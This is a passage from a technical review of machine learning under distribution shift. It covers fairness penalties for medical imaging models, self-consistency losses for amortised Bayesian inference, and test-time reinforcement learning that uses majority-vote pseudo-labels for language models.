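Makar and D'Amour use "separation" for a strong form of equalised odds in which, among patients with the same label, the model's predicted probabilities have the same distribution in both sexes. If the model satisfies separation, then R(woman, y) = R(man, y), so the bracket has the same value whatever the share of women. They call a model with this property risk invariant.

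For example, suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia, and a fair model misses 10% of the sick and flags 20% of the healthy in both sexes. Its error is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17% in every population the theory covers. A second model, which relies on sex, misses 5% of sick women and 50% of sick men, and flags 40% of healthy women and 2% of healthy men. In training, 90% of the sick are women and 90% of the healthy are men, so its error is 6.9%. If both shares fall to 10%, its error rises to 39%. The fair model is more accurate whenever both shares are below about 65%.

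The converse also holds for error rates. The share of women can change separately among the sick and the healthy, so a model whose error stays the same under all such changes must have equal error rates for both sexes. But neither property keeps the error constant when the overall rate of disease changes. If 60% of patients were sick, the fair model's error would be 14% instead of 17%, even though its true and false positive rates would be the same.

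Requiring fairness reduces accuracy in the training population, because the most accurate model there generally uses sex. Makar and D'Amour prove that the best model among those with stable risk satisfies separation, so requiring fairness of these models does not reduce accuracy further. This model uses only the part of the image that pneumonia affects, and they assume that a model can recover this part whatever the patient's sex. The assumption is plausible for pneumonia, but it would fail if the protected attribute were age and the disease were a heart condition that looks very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults.

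Demographic parity conflicts with stable risk in this setting because it rules out even the ideal model when pneumonia is more common in one sex. Forcing the model to predict pneumonia at the same rate for both sexes makes it compensate for sex, and that compensation is wrong at any hospital where the correlation between sex and pneumonia is different.

### A penalty that imitates an independent sample

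A direct way to enforce separation is to compare the features of men and women within each label, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and add the result to the training loss. Makar and D'Amour compare this conditional penalty with an indirect one, from an earlier paper by Makar, D'Amour and others, which uses weights. Each training image gets the weight

u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v),

where all three probabilities come from the training data. The weights turn the training set into an imitation of a population in which sex and disease are independent. The table shows the calculation for the training mix in their experiment, where "healthy" means an X-ray with no findings.

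| Patients | Share of training images | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 27% | 0.38 | 10.2% |
| Men with pneumonia | 3% | 6.6 | 19.8% |
| Healthy women | 7% | 3.4 | 23.8% |
| Healthy men | 63% | 0.73 | 46.2% |

Before weighting, 79% of the women and under 5% of the men have pneumonia. Afterwards the figure is 30% for both. Training then minimises

Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · MMD²(weighted features of women, weighted features of men).

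The importance weights described earlier make the training data resemble the deployment population, so developers need a deployment sample to estimate them. The weights discussed here instead make the training data resemble an artificial population, and they require only the label and sex of each training example. Like other weights, they cannot make up for a combination of label and sex that is missing from the training data.

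Independence in the weighted population doesn't guarantee separation. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick women and 10% of healthy women, but 55% of sick men and 25% of healthy men. If 30% of each sex is sick, it flags 34% of both, so it satisfies independence even though its error rates differ widely between the sexes. The classification loss has to rule out such models. Makar and D'Amour argue that it does so in practice, because the two terms together are meant to select the best risk-invariant model, which satisfies separation.

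The weighted penalty can be easier to estimate. Their training used batches of 64 images, which with the mix above contain on average 17 women and two men with pneumonia. The conditional penalty therefore estimates the distribution for men with pneumonia from two images, while the weighted penalty compares all 22 women with all 42 men. But the same two men carry 30% of the men's total weight, so the weighted estimate is also noisy. Makar and D'Amour warn that very unequal groups can make the weights unstable.

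### The X-ray experiment

Makar and D'Amour used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and kept 21,232 studies that showed either pneumonia or no findings. They removed healthy women from the training data until the mix matched the table. They then built six test populations in which the share of women among the sick, and of men among the healthy, ranged from 10% to 95%.

An ordinary network learned to use the patient's sex. It had the highest AUROC (the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one) in the training mix, but its performance fell quickly as the mix changed. A penalty on the unweighted difference between men and women, which encourages demographic parity, made the network depend on sex in the opposite direction. The conditional penalty removed part of the dependence. The weighted penalty lowered accuracy somewhat in the training mix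 but did best in the populations least like it. It also had the smallest violation of equalised odds and the smallest range of loss across the six populations. The unweighted penalty came closer to demographic parity than the weighted one, but its loss varied more across populations.

Surprisingly, the indirect penalty beat the direct one on the criterion that the direct one targets. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to the small groups in each batch, which made the conditional penalty's value in training a poor guide to its value on test images. Their way of choosing settings may have added to the problem. They rejected any setting whose penalty differed significantly from zero across five validation folds, but a noisy estimate is less likely to differ significantly, so a weak conditional penalty could pass. For other applications, they suggest comparing the conditional penalty on training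 and validation data, and switching to the weighted one if the values differ greatly.

The experiment needed no deployment sample, but it didn't test deployment at another hospital. All the images came from one collection, and resampling changed only the link between sex and disease, as the theory requires.

### A different causal structure needs a different penalty

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) ask for more than stable risk. They require that a model's prediction would stay the same if an irrelevant attribute Z had been different and everything else had stayed the same. If Z is sex, for example, nobody can observe the same patient with a different sex, so developers cannot check this directly. They can instead check for a statistical pattern that any such model must show, and this pattern depends on the causal structure.

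| Causal structure | Pattern to enforce | Fairness measure |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Predictions independent of Z within each label | Equalised odds |
| The input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to Z | Predictions independent of Z overall | Demographic parity |
| The input causes the label, and the way people selected the examples links the label to Z | Predictions independent of Z within each label | Equalised odds |

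For the last row, we also assume that Z provides no information about the label beyond this selection effect. Diagnosis from an X-ray belongs in the first row. Predicting heart disease from earlier exposure to risk factors may belong in one of the other rows, because the exposure contributes to the disease.

The second row is less intuitive than the first. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting from a product review's text whether readers will vote it helpful, with the review's sentiment as Z. Suppose that well-written reviews get more votes, and that book reviews get more votes and are more positive than other reviews. A badly written review with many votes is then probably about a book, and so probably positive. This links writing quality and sentiment among helpful reviews, even if they are unrelated overall. A penalty computed within each label would therefore discourage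 a model from using writing quality, which it should use.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT on text. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon clothing reviews to carry information about Z, then switched the alteration to see whether predictions changed. The model had to predict the review's score, which causes the text. With the conditional penalty, 1.4% of predictions changed. The best result with the marginal penalty, which compares predictions overall, was 2.8%, and strong versions of this penalty greatly reduced accuracy.

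The wrong penalty did clear harm in a test with real sentiment words. The model predicted whether a product was clothing, which again influences the text, and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. Predictions were more sensitive to the swap with the marginal penalty than with the conditional penalty or no penalty. When the model predicted helpful votes, where the text causes the label, only the marginal penalty kept accuracy stable as the link between sentiment and votes changed. An ordinary model did worse than chance once that link had reversed strongly enough.

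A suitable penalty can still be too strong. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task described earlier, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy at moderate weights. At high weights, the model gave every pair the same answer, which satisfies equalised odds but has a worst-group accuracy of zero. The pattern is only a necessary condition for invariance to Z, so a model can show it and still respond to Z in individual cases. Someone who knows how the data arose must also specify the causal structure.

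### Several shifts at once

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) examines what changes between real clinical sites. Its first example is a model that identified skin conditions from photographs, trained on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. The model's top-three accuracy is the share of cases in which its top three guesses included the right condition. On held-out cases from the same service, this accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

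Makar and D'Amour's argument implies that equalised odds is the right criterion here, because the condition causes the photograph. Equalised odds carries over to a new site if patients of the same age, sex and condition look the same there. Schrouff and colleagues devised a test for such assumptions. They draw a causal graph of the task, and for each variable they reweight the datasets from the two sites until its causes have the same distribution in both. If the variable still differs between the sites, the site affects it directly.

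In the dermatology data, the patients, the frequency of conditions and the photographs all differed by site. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 in the US data. Among patients of the same age and sex, three conditions differed significantly in frequency between the sites. The photographs differed even after the researchers accounted for age, sex and condition. For instance, older women with one type of benign growth had a median of three photographs per case in the US data and five in the Colombian data. Makar and D'Amour's weights address only the link between condition and patient group, so they would not have corrected the differences between photographs.

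The second case used intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days, using 80% of the 17,641 patients in general units. They then tested it on another 10% of those patients and on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. Accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both types of unit, but patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the cardiac ones.

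Correcting the model for fairness in the general units made it less fair in the cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions after training until equalised odds held almost exactly across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units it rose to 11.4 points, and the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16. The reversal for patients aged 45 to 64 may explain part of this, since a correction in their favour adds to the advantage they already had in the cardiac units. The causal structure was also less suitable than in dermatology, because the researchers' graph includes previous illnesses and treatments among the causes of a long stay.

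The method corrected finished predictions, so a penalty during training might not have failed in the same way. Still, the result shows that equalised odds at the source does not ensure equalised odds at a new site when patients with the same label differ between sites. The test that revealed these differences used labelled cases from the new site, so even a small labelled sample can help a developer decide whether to try a penalty, although the test may miss real differences when there are few cases.

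A hospital's patient population also changes over time. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* reviews studies in which prediction models lost accuracy on later records and drifted by different amounts at different institutions.

### Do the fairest models stay the fairest?

Even if equalised odds often fails to transfer, the fairest model in training might still be the fairest of the available models elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models covered four tasks, four protected attributes or combinations (age, race, sex, and sex with race) and six training methods. The fairness gap was the difference between two groups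 in the rate of the error that matters most for screening, which was missing a disease in the disease tasks and declaring a sick patient healthy in the task of recognising a normal X-ray.

Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. Several methods, including group DRO and a version of DANN whose discriminator predicts the patient's demographic group instead of the dataset, reduced these gaps in the Boston data with little loss of overall performance. But for recognising normal X-rays, models with a smaller fairness gap had a larger difference between groups in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

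Performance at the new sites correlated closely with performance in Boston, but fairness did so only in some cases. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the fairness gap between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap elsewhere. For detecting a collapsed lung, the correlation for sex and race combined was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation, three had a positive one below 0.5, and in the other eight fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere.

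Yang and colleagues explain these changes by tracking each group separately. The change in the gap between two groups equals the change in error for one minus the change for the other. In one example, a model trained on CheXpert wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Even if training closes the gap, error can still rise more for one group than the other at a new hospital.

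Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model without data from the new site. They used 42 combinations of test set, task and attribute, and first discarded models with poor overall performance. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller fairness gaps at the new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap in training. DANN had the smallest average gap of the training methods when the researchers picked each method's fairest model in training. The reported p-values, as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, are far too small for a rank test on 42 combinations. They appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same results, so they overstate how certain the ranking is.

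DANN's success fits poorly with the causal theory, because DANN hides the patient's group overall, which is the aim of the unweighted penalty that did badly in Makar and D'Amour's experiment. Yang and colleagues also tried CDANN, which hides the group within each class and is closer to equalised odds, but DANN did better. The results may differ because the disease was about 17 times as common in one sex as in the other in Makar and D'Amour's training data. When groups have similar disease rates, hiding the group overall is nearly the same as hiding it within each class. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They warn that hiding the group is wrong when the group has a real effect on the disease, as sex does for breast cancer.

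External validation of other radiology models also points to shifts beyond the one in Makar and D'Amour's theory. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy people they correctly clear) on outside data, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. A change in how common a disease is would not affect specificity, so large losses suggest that healthy people's images, or the people classed as healthy, differ between sites.

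### Synthetic images in place of a deployment sample

*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) changes the training data instead of adding a penalty. It first trains a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images with a requested diagnosis and, in some versions, a requested sex or hospital. It then generates images with this model and trains a classifier on the real and synthetic images together.

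When they request both a diagnosis and an attribute, they keep each diagnosis as common as it is in the original data but make every value of the attribute equally likely for each diagnosis. The attribute is therefore independent of the disease in the synthetic data, as in the population that Makar and D'Amour's weights imitate. The weights would count each of the few men with pneumonia 6.6 times, whereas the generator produces new images of such men. The new images are useful only if they are correct and more varied than the originals.

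The generator can also learn from unlabelled images. Ktena and colleagues used unlabelled images from the deployment sites in only one of their three tasks. The table gives results at the new sites as relative changes. AUC is the same as AUROC.

| Task | Unlabelled images used to train the generator | From the deployment sites? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in lymph-node tissue | 1.8 million patches from the training hospitals | No | Accuracy up 48.5% compared with no image transformations, and 3.2% compared with colour changes |
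| Five conditions in chest X-rays | Images from the training collection with uncertain labels | No | Average AUC up 5.2%, gap between the sexes down 44.6% |
| 27 skin conditions | Images from Australia and Colombia | Yes | Sensitivity for three skin cancers up 63.5%, gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller |

For lymph-node tissue, colour changes alone account for most of the gain, as they did for plain training in WILDS 2.0. Synthetic images helped more when labels were scarce, and also narrowed the accuracy gap between the training hospitals by 20 points.

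The largest single gain on X-rays was for an enlarged heart, with a classifier trained only on synthetic images raising the AUC by 21.1%. The gap between racial groups fell by 31.7% on images from the training collection. The gap can't be measured at the new site because that collection doesn't record race.

The skin result comes from the Australian data, after the researchers limited the training set to at most 100 images of the less common sex. That sex was the majority in the Australian data, so a model that learned to recognise cancers in patients of that sex could gain a lot. The 63.5% rise is also relative, so it could mean going from 20% to 33% or from 50% to 82%.

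Ktena and colleagues always included the Australian and Colombian images when they trained the skin generator, so their results don't let us measure how much those images contributed. The X-ray gains show that synthetic data can help without any images from the new site. They report 6,639 images for both the Australian test set and the whole Australian dataset, so the generator may have trained on the test images themselves, without their labels. If so, the result applies to those patients and may overstate performance on future patients at the site.

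The generator learns what Australian photographs look like from unlabelled Australian images, but it learns which diagnosis goes with which picture from the labelled US data. If a disease looks different in Australia, the generator may attach the wrong diagnosis to a realistic picture.

Synthetic images have helped in other work too. The systematic review of radiology models cites a model whose AUC on outside data rose from 0.836 to 0.933 with images from a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) uses synthetic X-rays that developers can control in fine detail for the same purposes.

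A generator may fail for the groups that need it. Ktena and colleagues warn that it may be unable to generate images of a rare combination of diagnosis and attribute, may generate only one version of it, or may generate it incorrectly, which would teach the classifier to make confident mistakes. Dermatologists diagnosed their synthetic images about as accurately as real ones. That is reassuring about average quality, but a developer would still need to run the same check for each combination, and the rarest combinations have the fewest real images for comparison.

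## Self-consistency for inference from simulators to real observations

Ktena and colleagues mixed synthetic images with real labelled ones, but in some sciences every labelled example is synthetic, because the label is a quantity that nobody can observe, such as how quickly a person gathers evidence before making a decision. Researchers simulate data from known values of this quantity, train a network to recover the values, and apply it to real observations. The distribution shift is from simulated to real data, and the real observations are an unlabelled deployment sample. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the training loss that penalises the network when its output on those observations violates Bayes' rule.

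### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Let θ be the unknown quantity, or parameter, and x the observation. A statistical model has two parts. The prior p(θ) gives the probability of each value of θ before anyone sees the data. The likelihood p(x | θ) gives the probability of observing x if θ is the true value. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, which is the probability of each θ given the observation:

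p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator p(x), or marginal likelihood, is the average of the likelihood over the prior and is usually hard to compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing it by drawing a long sequence of values of θ whose distribution approaches the posterior. MCMC is accurate but slow, and researchers have to rerun it for every new dataset.

Amortised inference moves most of the cost to a single round of training. Researchers draw N values θₙ from the prior, simulate an observation xₙ from each, and train a network q that outputs a probability distribution over θ for any x. Training minimises

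−(1/N) Σₙ log q(θₙ | xₙ).

This loss is strictly proper, which means that only the correct distribution gives the lowest expected loss. For example, if an event has a 30% chance, a forecast of 30% has an expected log loss of 0.611, while a forecast of 50% has 0.693. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, q(θ | x) therefore equals the posterior. Once trained, the network computes q(θ | x) for a new observation almost instantly.

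### Why the network fails on unusual observations

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) points out that the simulation loss measures the error in q averaged over simulated observations. Observations that the simulator rarely produces therefore hardly affect the loss.

Suppose the prior on θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation is θ plus noise of variance 1. Simulated observations then have mean 0 and variance 2. Out of 1,024 simulations, about two will exceed 4 and almost certainly none will exceed 8. If the real observations are near 8, the network's answers depend on how it extrapolates. Real observations can fall outside the simulated range because the prior is wrong, the simulator leaves something out, or there are too few simulations.

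MCMC does not have this problem, because it evaluates the prior and likelihood at the actual observation. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortised inference, makes the same contrast and warns that a network's output for data unlike its simulations may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

### A condition that every correct posterior satisfies

Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

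p(x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x).

The left side does not contain θ, so the right side must have the same value for every θ. If we replace the true posterior with the network's q, any error in q makes the ratio vary. Schmitt, Habermann and colleagues, in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, turned this into a loss so that networks could learn from fewer simulations. For one observation, the loss is the variance of the log ratio:

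Var [log p(x | θ) + log p(θ) − log q(θ | x)],

where θ varies over values drawn from the network's current output. Mishra and colleagues average this variance over M real observations and add it to the simulation loss with weight λ. Computing it does not require the true θ for any of those observations.

Self-consistency here means that the network's output obeys Bayes' rule. It differs from consistency regularisation and from majority voting among a language model's answers, which is also called self-consistency.

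If p(x | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | x) equals the same constant A for every θ, then q(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / A. Since q(θ | x) must integrate to 1 over θ, A equals p(x) and q is the posterior. The self-consistency loss is therefore also strictly proper.

Here the prior and likelihood determine the correct posterior for any observation, whereas nothing in the data determined the correct labels for the unlabelled purple and green digits. The deployment sample only supplies the observations at which training applies the prior and likelihood, which helps explain why a few observations can be useful.

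### Calculating the loss for one observation

Take the same prior and noise, and suppose the observation is 4. Up to a constant, the log of likelihood times prior is

−½(4 − θ)² − ½θ² = −(θ − 2)² + constant,

so the posterior is N(2, 0.5). If the network outputs N(m, 0.5), then log q is −(θ − m)² plus a constant.

- With m = 2, the squared terms cancel, the log ratio is constant, and the loss is 0.
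- With m = 1.5, the log ratio is −(θ − 2)² + (θ − 1.5)² = θ − 1.75, plus a constant. Under the network's output, θ has variance 0.5, so the loss is 0.5.

For any m the loss is 2(m − 2)², so lowering it moves the mean towards 2.

A loss of zero identifies the right answer in this example, but other values can be misleading. If the network outputs N(m, s²), the loss is 4(m − 2)²s² + 2(½ − s²)². An output of N(0, 0.0001) has a loss of about 0.5, the same as N(1.5, 0.5), even though it is concentrated near 0, far from the correct mean of 2. Its loss is this low because we compare the ratio at values of θ drawn from the network's output, and the values drawn from N(0, 0.0001) are all nearly equal.

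For the same reason, the loss can fail to detect that the network has missed part of the posterior. Suppose the true posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks and the network outputs only one of them, with the right shape. The ratio is then p(x)/2 at every value drawn, so the variance is zero although the network has missed half of the probability. Mishra and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by requiring the drawn values to cover every θ that the true posterior allows. Nobody can check this without knowing something about the true posterior.

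### Results on a normal model

Mishra and colleagues first used a version of this example that has a known exact posterior, with 2, 10 or 100 parameters. The standard setting had 10 parameters, 1,024 simulations centred on 0, and 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 in every dimension. They tested the networks on observations centred on values from 0 to 11.

Without the self-consistency loss, the network failed once the observations reached 2, where its posterior had almost no variance. With the loss, the posterior was nearly exact even at 11. The results changed with the setting as follows:

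- **Number of parameters.** The posterior was nearly exact with 2 and 10 parameters. With 100 it was much better than without the loss, but not exact.
- **Number of unlabelled observations.** The researchers tried 1, 4 and 32, and four were enough for a clear improvement.
- **Location of the unlabelled observations.** The large gains required observations at least slightly different from the simulations. Samples centred on 1, 2, 3 and 5 all worked.

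The sample therefore did not have to match the test data. But extrapolation is unusually easy in this model, because the posterior mean is always half the observation and the variance is always ½, so a network that learns this rule from observations near 3 can apply it to an observation of 11.

### Results on air traffic, neurons and images

The second study used annual numbers of air passengers from 15 European countries to the United States between 2004 and 2019. A five-parameter statistical model predicted each year's change from the previous change, household debt and GDP per person. The networks trained on 1,024 simulations, either alone or with real data from 4, 8 or all 15 countries. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the network's posterior and one from MCMC, averaged over all 15 countries. This distance measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution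 into the other, so lower is better.

| Parameter | Simulations only | 4 countries | 8 countries | 15 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Effect of previous change | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Effect of GDP per person | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| Noise (log scale) | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

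With all 15 countries in the deployment sample, the distances fell by 89% to 96%, but the network had then trained on every observation in the test. The results with four countries are a better guide to performance on new data, and they are mixed. If training reduced the distances for four typical countries to zero and left the other 11 unchanged, the average distance would fall by 4/15, or 27%. The actual reductions were 62% and 57% for the first two parameters, but only 27%, 14% and 7% for the others. With eight countries, the same calculation gives 53%, and the actual reductions ranged from 44% to 66%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the countries in the deployment sample.

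More simulations did not substitute for real data. With 40,960 simulations, the distance for the effect of the previous change was 0.088 without the self-consistency loss and 0.018 with the loss computed on real data from all 15 countries. When Mishra and colleagues computed the loss on simulated observations instead, as Schmitt and colleagues had done, the distance was 0.133, and the network did worse than with the simulation loss alone on four of the five parameters. A variational autoencoder that used the known likelihood but trained only on simulated data did about as well as the ordinary network, so knowing the likelihood was not enough either.

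A third study used the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the voltage of a neuron with five differential equations. The networks learned from 32,768 simulations to infer seven parameters from a series of 200 voltages. The 1,024 unlabelled series were also simulated, but from a wider range of parameters. On 1,000 test series from unusual parameters, the network with self-consistency made less biased predictions of the voltages in almost every case. This shows that the method can handle long time series, but the study did not test it on real neurons, which may differ from the equations.

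The last study removed blur from images of handwritten zeros, with each image's 784 pixels as the parameters. The network learned from 12,000 simulated pairs whose original images were already blurred, a deliberately wrong prior, and from 400 unlabelled observations of sharp originals. On 580 other images, self-consistency made the reconstructions smoother and more like the originals, with uncertainty concentrated along the edges of the digits. Mishra and colleagues support this with example images rather than an error score. Similarity to the original is also not quite what the loss optimises, because the posterior under a prior of blurred images need not favour sharp ones.

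### A regulariser or a loss with the same optimum?

Mishra and colleagues argue that the self-consistency loss should not be called a regulariser. In their sense, a regulariser changes the answer that training aims for, as the Jacobian penalty does. The exact posterior minimises both the simulation loss and the self-consistency loss, so it also minimises their sum, whatever λ is and wherever the real observations come from.

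The claim is correct for a network that can represent the exact posterior for every observation. It fails for a network that cannot. Suppose a very limited network must output the same distribution N(c, 0.5) for every x, and the deployment sample is a single observation of 4. Apart from a constant, the simulation loss is c² and the self-consistency loss is 2(c − 2)². Their weighted sum is lowest at

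c = 4λ / (1 + 2λ),

which is 1.33 when λ is 1 and 1.90 when λ is 10, so λ does control a trade-off. A network that can output N(x/2, 0.5) minimises both losses at once, and λ no longer matters. Real networks are somewhere in between, and they train on a finite number of simulations.

The self-consistency loss is still a regulariser in the broader sense used for the other methods. Many networks fit the simulated pairs equally well, and the loss favours those that also satisfy Bayes' rule on real observations.

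λ also affects whether training works. Early in training, the network's output is so poor that the self-consistency loss can be very large, and using that loss alone often made training diverge. Setting λ to 1 usually worked for problems with few parameters. For the images, the researchers kept λ at zero for the first 20 passes through the data and raised it to 1 over the next 20.

### Wrong priors and wrong measurements

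A feature-matching term, for example, changes the target. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues, 2025) applies MMD and DANN to networks trained on simulations. Both methods train the network to remove information that distinguishes simulated observations from real ones.

This is harmful when the prior is wrong. If real observations are near 4 and simulated ones near 0, location is what distinguishes them. A network that discards the location can only output the prior, N(0, 1), while the correct posterior is N(2, 0.5). The failure resembles the one Zhao and colleagues found when class proportions differ, with θ in place of the class. Elsemüller and colleagues observed such failures in their tests. Mishra and colleagues compared several methods on a two-parameter normal model. When the prior was wrong,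 MMD, DANN and a method that adds noise to the simulations all failed, while self-consistency remained accurate.

Feature matching can work better than self-consistency when the measurement is wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 3 to a reading that should have been 1, so it reports 4. The posterior for a reading of 1 is N(0.5, 0.5), but self-consistency trains the network to output N(2, 0.5), the posterior for a reading of 4. Elsemüller and colleagues found that matching features reduced the effect of noise and other influences missing from the simulator.

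Self-consistency thus makes the network's estimates agree with MCMC's, even when both sets of estimates are wrong. In the air-traffic study, the distances measure agreement with MCMC because nobody knows the true parameters. A researcher who gets a low distance still has to check whether the statistical model describes air traffic well.

### When the likelihood is unknown

Many simulators can generate data but provide no formula for p(x | θ). Researchers can train a second network to estimate the likelihood, but the self-consistency loss is then no longer strictly proper. For example, if the likelihood network gives every θ the same likelihood and the posterior network always outputs the prior, the ratio is constant and the loss is zero. For the observation of 4, the posterior network would output N(0, 1) instead of N(2, 0.5).

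The simulation loss discourages this solution because it trains both networks on simulated pairs. But the likelihood network gets little training on values of θ that are rare in the simulations, and these may be the ones that explain the real data. On the normal model, Mishra and colleagues still found an improvement with a learned likelihood, but the posterior, particularly its standard deviation, was less accurate than with a known likelihood.

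*Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports less consistent benefits. It uses the ratio to estimate p(x), which measures how well a statistical model explains the data and is used to compare models. In the worked example, averaging the log ratio over draws from the correct posterior gives log p(4) = −5.27. The same calculation with the wrong posterior, N(1.5, 0.5), gives −5.52, which makes the model look worse than it is.

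They tested this on decisions and response times from 17 people. With a known likelihood and all 17 people in the deployment sample, the estimates were almost perfect. When the sample included only ten people, the errors were slightly larger for the seven left out. Self-consistency did not appear to help with a learned likelihood. Similarly, with a known likelihood on the air-traffic data, accuracy improved mainly for countries in the sample. This supports the more cautious reading of the earlier averages. In a normal model with unlabelled data centred on 5, a small error also remained for test data centred on 8.

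Kucharský and colleagues acknowledge that when the likelihood is known, researchers could usually run MCMC instead. The network's advantage is speed, which matters most when there are many datasets. It loses much of that advantage if it is accurate only on the datasets it trained on. The loss also requires networks that can compute log q quickly, which makes it less practical with diffusion models and flow matching, two popular types of generative network.

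*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, 2026) offers an alternative for simulators without a known likelihood. The method gives more weight to simulations that resemble the observed data, then trains a network designed to tolerate mismatches between simulated and observed data. It improved accuracy and calibration over standard methods in two synthetic examples and a real one. But the weights depend on the observed data, so a very different dataset may require new training.

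### Real observations that arrive over time

In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) first train a network on simulations. They then drop the simulation loss and train it on one real dataset after another with self-consistency alone. At the end, they test it on all the datasets.

In a linear regression task with nine real datasets and one simulated one, this simple procedure did worse overall than training on simulations only. Training on each new dataset made the network's answers for earlier ones worse, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The same happened with the 15 countries in the air-traffic data. The exact posterior minimises the loss on every dataset, but these networks did not reach it on all of them, so improving one answer made others worse.

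The researchers tried two remedies. In episodic replay, the network keeps training on a few stored observations from earlier datasets. This worked best, and for the air-traffic data it required storing only eight of the 15 countries. Elastic weight consolidation stores no observations and instead adds the penalty

(λ/2) Σⱼ Wⱼ (Φⱼ − Φⱼ*)²

for each earlier dataset, where Φⱼ is a network weight, Φⱼ* is its value after training on that dataset, and Wⱼ estimates its importance. This is a regulariser even in the narrower sense, because it holds the weights near old values whether or not the new posterior requires them to change. It reduced forgetting, but in the regression task the result was only slightly better than training on simulations alone.

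How the researchers calculate importance may be part of the reason. They set Wⱼ to the average squared gradient of the self-consistency loss on the earlier dataset. If the network has learned that dataset perfectly, the loss is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. Every Wⱼ is then zero, and the penalty does not protect the weights that produced the perfect answers.

Forgetting was not a noticeable problem in a third task, which used eight datasets from experiments on attention. The researchers suggest this is because the datasets were similar, with average accuracies of 90% to 95% and mean response times of 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. Even without a remedy for forgetting, self-consistency clearly beat training on simulations alone.

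## Language models trained to agree with themselves

The self-consistency loss for simulators is lowest at the correct posterior, because the prior and likelihood determine what is correct. Developers training a language model on unlabelled questions have no such formula, so many reward the model for giving the same answer repeatedly or for treating two versions of a prompt alike. This can work when the model is usually right, but a model can also give the same wrong answer consistently.

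### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained language models on the test questions themselves, without the answers, so the deployment sample was perfectly matched. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), has four steps for each question:

1. The model writes 64 responses, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
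3. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, compares the rewards of 32 of the responses. It makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The table gives the average accuracy of a single response in per cent, before and after training. The first three benchmarks contain maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. A dash means that no result was reported.

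| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
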